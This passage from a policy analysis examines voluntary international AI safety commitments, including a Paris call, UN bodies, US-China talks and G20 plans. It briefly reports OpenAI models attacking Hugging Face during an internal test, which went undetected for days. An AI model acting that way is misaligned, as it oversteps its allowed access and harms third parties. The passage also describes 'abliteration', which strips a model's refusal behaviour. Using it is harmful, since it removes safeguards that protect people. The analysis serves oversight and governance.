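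| Shutdown | Build ways to stop models under their control, including in training and internal use | Nothing about when a company must use them |
| Warnings | Work with governments on alerts and shared information about serious incidents | They will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Stripped safeguards | Acknowledge the risk when people remove a model's protections | No measure against it |
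| Governance | Work towards clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | Nobody outside the company checks |

The shutdown promise is the most useful because it covers training and internal use. Governments at earlier summits concentrated on tests before release, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. However, a company can stop a model only after someone notices it misbehaving, which took OpenAI days in July. The signatories also recognised the need for real-time monitoring, but in weaker language.

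The testing promise changes less. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute that summer, and a company could do the same again while remaining "consistent with existing practices". That phrase is not necessarily meant to deceive, because it also protects developers that already have good arrangements.

The passage on safeguards mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a downloaded model to remove the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests. This matters most to companies such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish model weights, and to Hugging Face, which hosts them. The Paris signatories could have promised to run the tests of harmful retraining that the Singapore scientists found to be very rare, but they only acknowledged the problem.

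Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. This would address a weakness of the Hiroshima reports, which outsiders cannot easily compare. But someone would have to decide which results are sensitive, and a company could withhold the results readers most need by calling them sensitive.

### Who would enforce it

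Nobody enforces the Paris call. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews. BetaKit doubted how much the promises could achieve without the United States, China, Google and Meta, none of which had signed. xAI has not signed either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the 2025 appeal for global red lines, said the text lacked force. According to Stanciuc, it sets no shared limits on risk. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised to say what level of risk they would not accept.

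Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's wording but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he said anyone who trusted voluntary standards should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge. A shooter killed several people in that British Columbia town in February 2026, months after OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

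The call's strongest wording seems to answer him. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, and accept those authorities' oversight. But the value of that promise depends on how strong the standards are. Canada has no general AI law and so no authority that sets them for developers, and Martin-Bariteau complained that Carney does not seem to like regulators. If Ottawa wrote such standards, OpenAI would find it a little harder to object, because it would already have publicly promised to comply with them.

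### Fewer governments, but developers inside

All six Paris governments except France had also signed in September. Fifteen of the September signatories did not sign in Paris, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. The French presidency did not list any of the fifteen as attending, so the missing signatures are not good evidence that they had changed their minds. Macron's meeting was small, and the signatories left the text open for others to join.

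The European Commission's absence matters more. It was the only September signatory that can order a frontier developer to hand over information or withdraw a model. It signed the September text, which no company had joined, but not the Paris call, in which OpenAI and Anthropic made promises. If its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Paris call, the developers' promises would be in a document also signed by a regulator that can act on breaches of related EU law.

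The developers' signatures still have some value. In June Amodei had asked for an American-led coalition, and in November he signed a French-led text that the US government had not joined. Macron was wrong to say he had obtained commitments "from everyone", since Bessent took part but his government did not sign. But it evidently did not stop American companies from signing. Singapore had brought the companies' researchers to a meeting as individuals, while France got commitments from the companies themselves, though the loose wording made this easier.

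Macron had used a similar method in 2019. That March a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Two months later Macron and Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary promise by governments and companies to stop terrorist material from spreading online. The United States declined to join. That October a gunman in Halle, Germany, livestreamed another attack, and the companies used a new joint procedure to find and remove copies. The United States joined in 2021.

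The Christchurch Call is the best reason to take the Paris call seriously. It was voluntary and began without the United States, but within five months it led to a procedure that companies used in an emergency. However, Facebook, Google and Twitter all signed it in 2019, and none of them wanted murder videos on its site, so removing them required little sacrifice. An AI company that stops a training run may fall weeks behind a rival, and Google and Meta, two of the main rivals, have promised nothing in Paris.

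### Forums that include the great powers

The governments that signed in September want the UN to take up their proposal for an institution, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day of its launch. The UN already has two places to discuss it. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against and China in favour, and the Dialogue first met that July.

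That vote is some of the clearest evidence that governments can set up an AI body over American objections, but the body is a panel that studies risks. The panel published its first thematic brief on the same day as the September call and warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that Guterres encouraged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the panel. He had to rely on encouragement because the panel cannot make companies show it anything.

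The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, would be a good time for Norway and Finland to present a concrete plan. They could propose two or three capability thresholds and say who would call states together when a model crossed one. Every UN member, including the United States and China, could then accept or reject a specific proposal, which the September text does not let them do.

The United States and China have meanwhile started talks of their own. On 20 September, the day before the Nordic launch, officials of both countries promised more discussion of AI safety. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four days later, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called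 it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Both governments had been planning since May to reopen their talks, so the Nordic call probably did not prompt them.

Talks between the United States and China could achieve things that no group of middle powers can, because both governments have legal power over the companies that build frontier models. But if an American AI agent intrudes on a ministry in Canberra or Oslo, neither Washington nor Beijing has to tell anyone there. Other governments therefore have a good reason to build a reporting system even if the talks go well.

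Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 could connect the two efforts. According to Libnanews, Burnham told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers, but the American government opposed new AI rules during its presidency in 2026. Burnham will face the same choice India faced in New Delhi, between a text that the United States and China will both sign and one with specific duties.

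A limited goal might avoid that choice. Britain could ask the G20 to agree on what counts as a serious incident and leave testing and thresholds for later. The United States has agreed to an incident channel with China, so it would find it awkward to oppose incident reporting in principle.

### What has followed

Several signatories of the September call have since taken steps that match its requests, including Singapore's proposed pilot for incident reports, Australia's plans for frontier developers and Norway's agreement with Britain. Singapore's proposal is the most likely to have been influenced by the call, although the Singapore Consensus had already recommended shared reporting. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and governments needed practical ways to involve more countries. The other governments had their own reasons to act,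 such as the intrusion on Australia's websites.

The call's effect on companies is just as uncertain. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier models on 14 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI published its own safety proposals on the day the call was launched. If these companies accept more outside testing, the call will be only one possible cause.

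The September call is weak on the three-part test as it stands. The leaders set no date for another meeting, appointed no staff and assigned no task that outsiders could check. The best evidence of continuity is the Paris call, which five of the same governments signed seven weeks later.

The Paris call could do better, because outsiders can check whether some of its promises are kept. Anyone will be able to see whether the public repository opens and which companies put results in it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the obvious body to run it. The signatories already want the network's help in making results comparable, and its members have written the guidance for doing so. The call was only a month old in early December, so an empty repository would not yet have proved much.

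Outsiders cannot see whether a developer's shutdown mechanism works, because it covers training and internal use. A company could show them without revealing secrets by inviting testers from a safety institute to a drill, where they would time staff stopping a running model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have agreements with the British institute, so either could arrange such a drill without a new treaty.

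Governments also promised secure channels through which AI company employees can report serious risks without retaliation. They can keep this promise without help from the United States, China or any developer. It adds fairly little in Finland, France and the Netherlands, because EU law already protects whistleblowers. It would be a bigger change in Canada, where protection for private-sector employees is much weaker. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could use a Canadian channel to report a dangerous model, but Canadian law could not stop the company from dismissing her.
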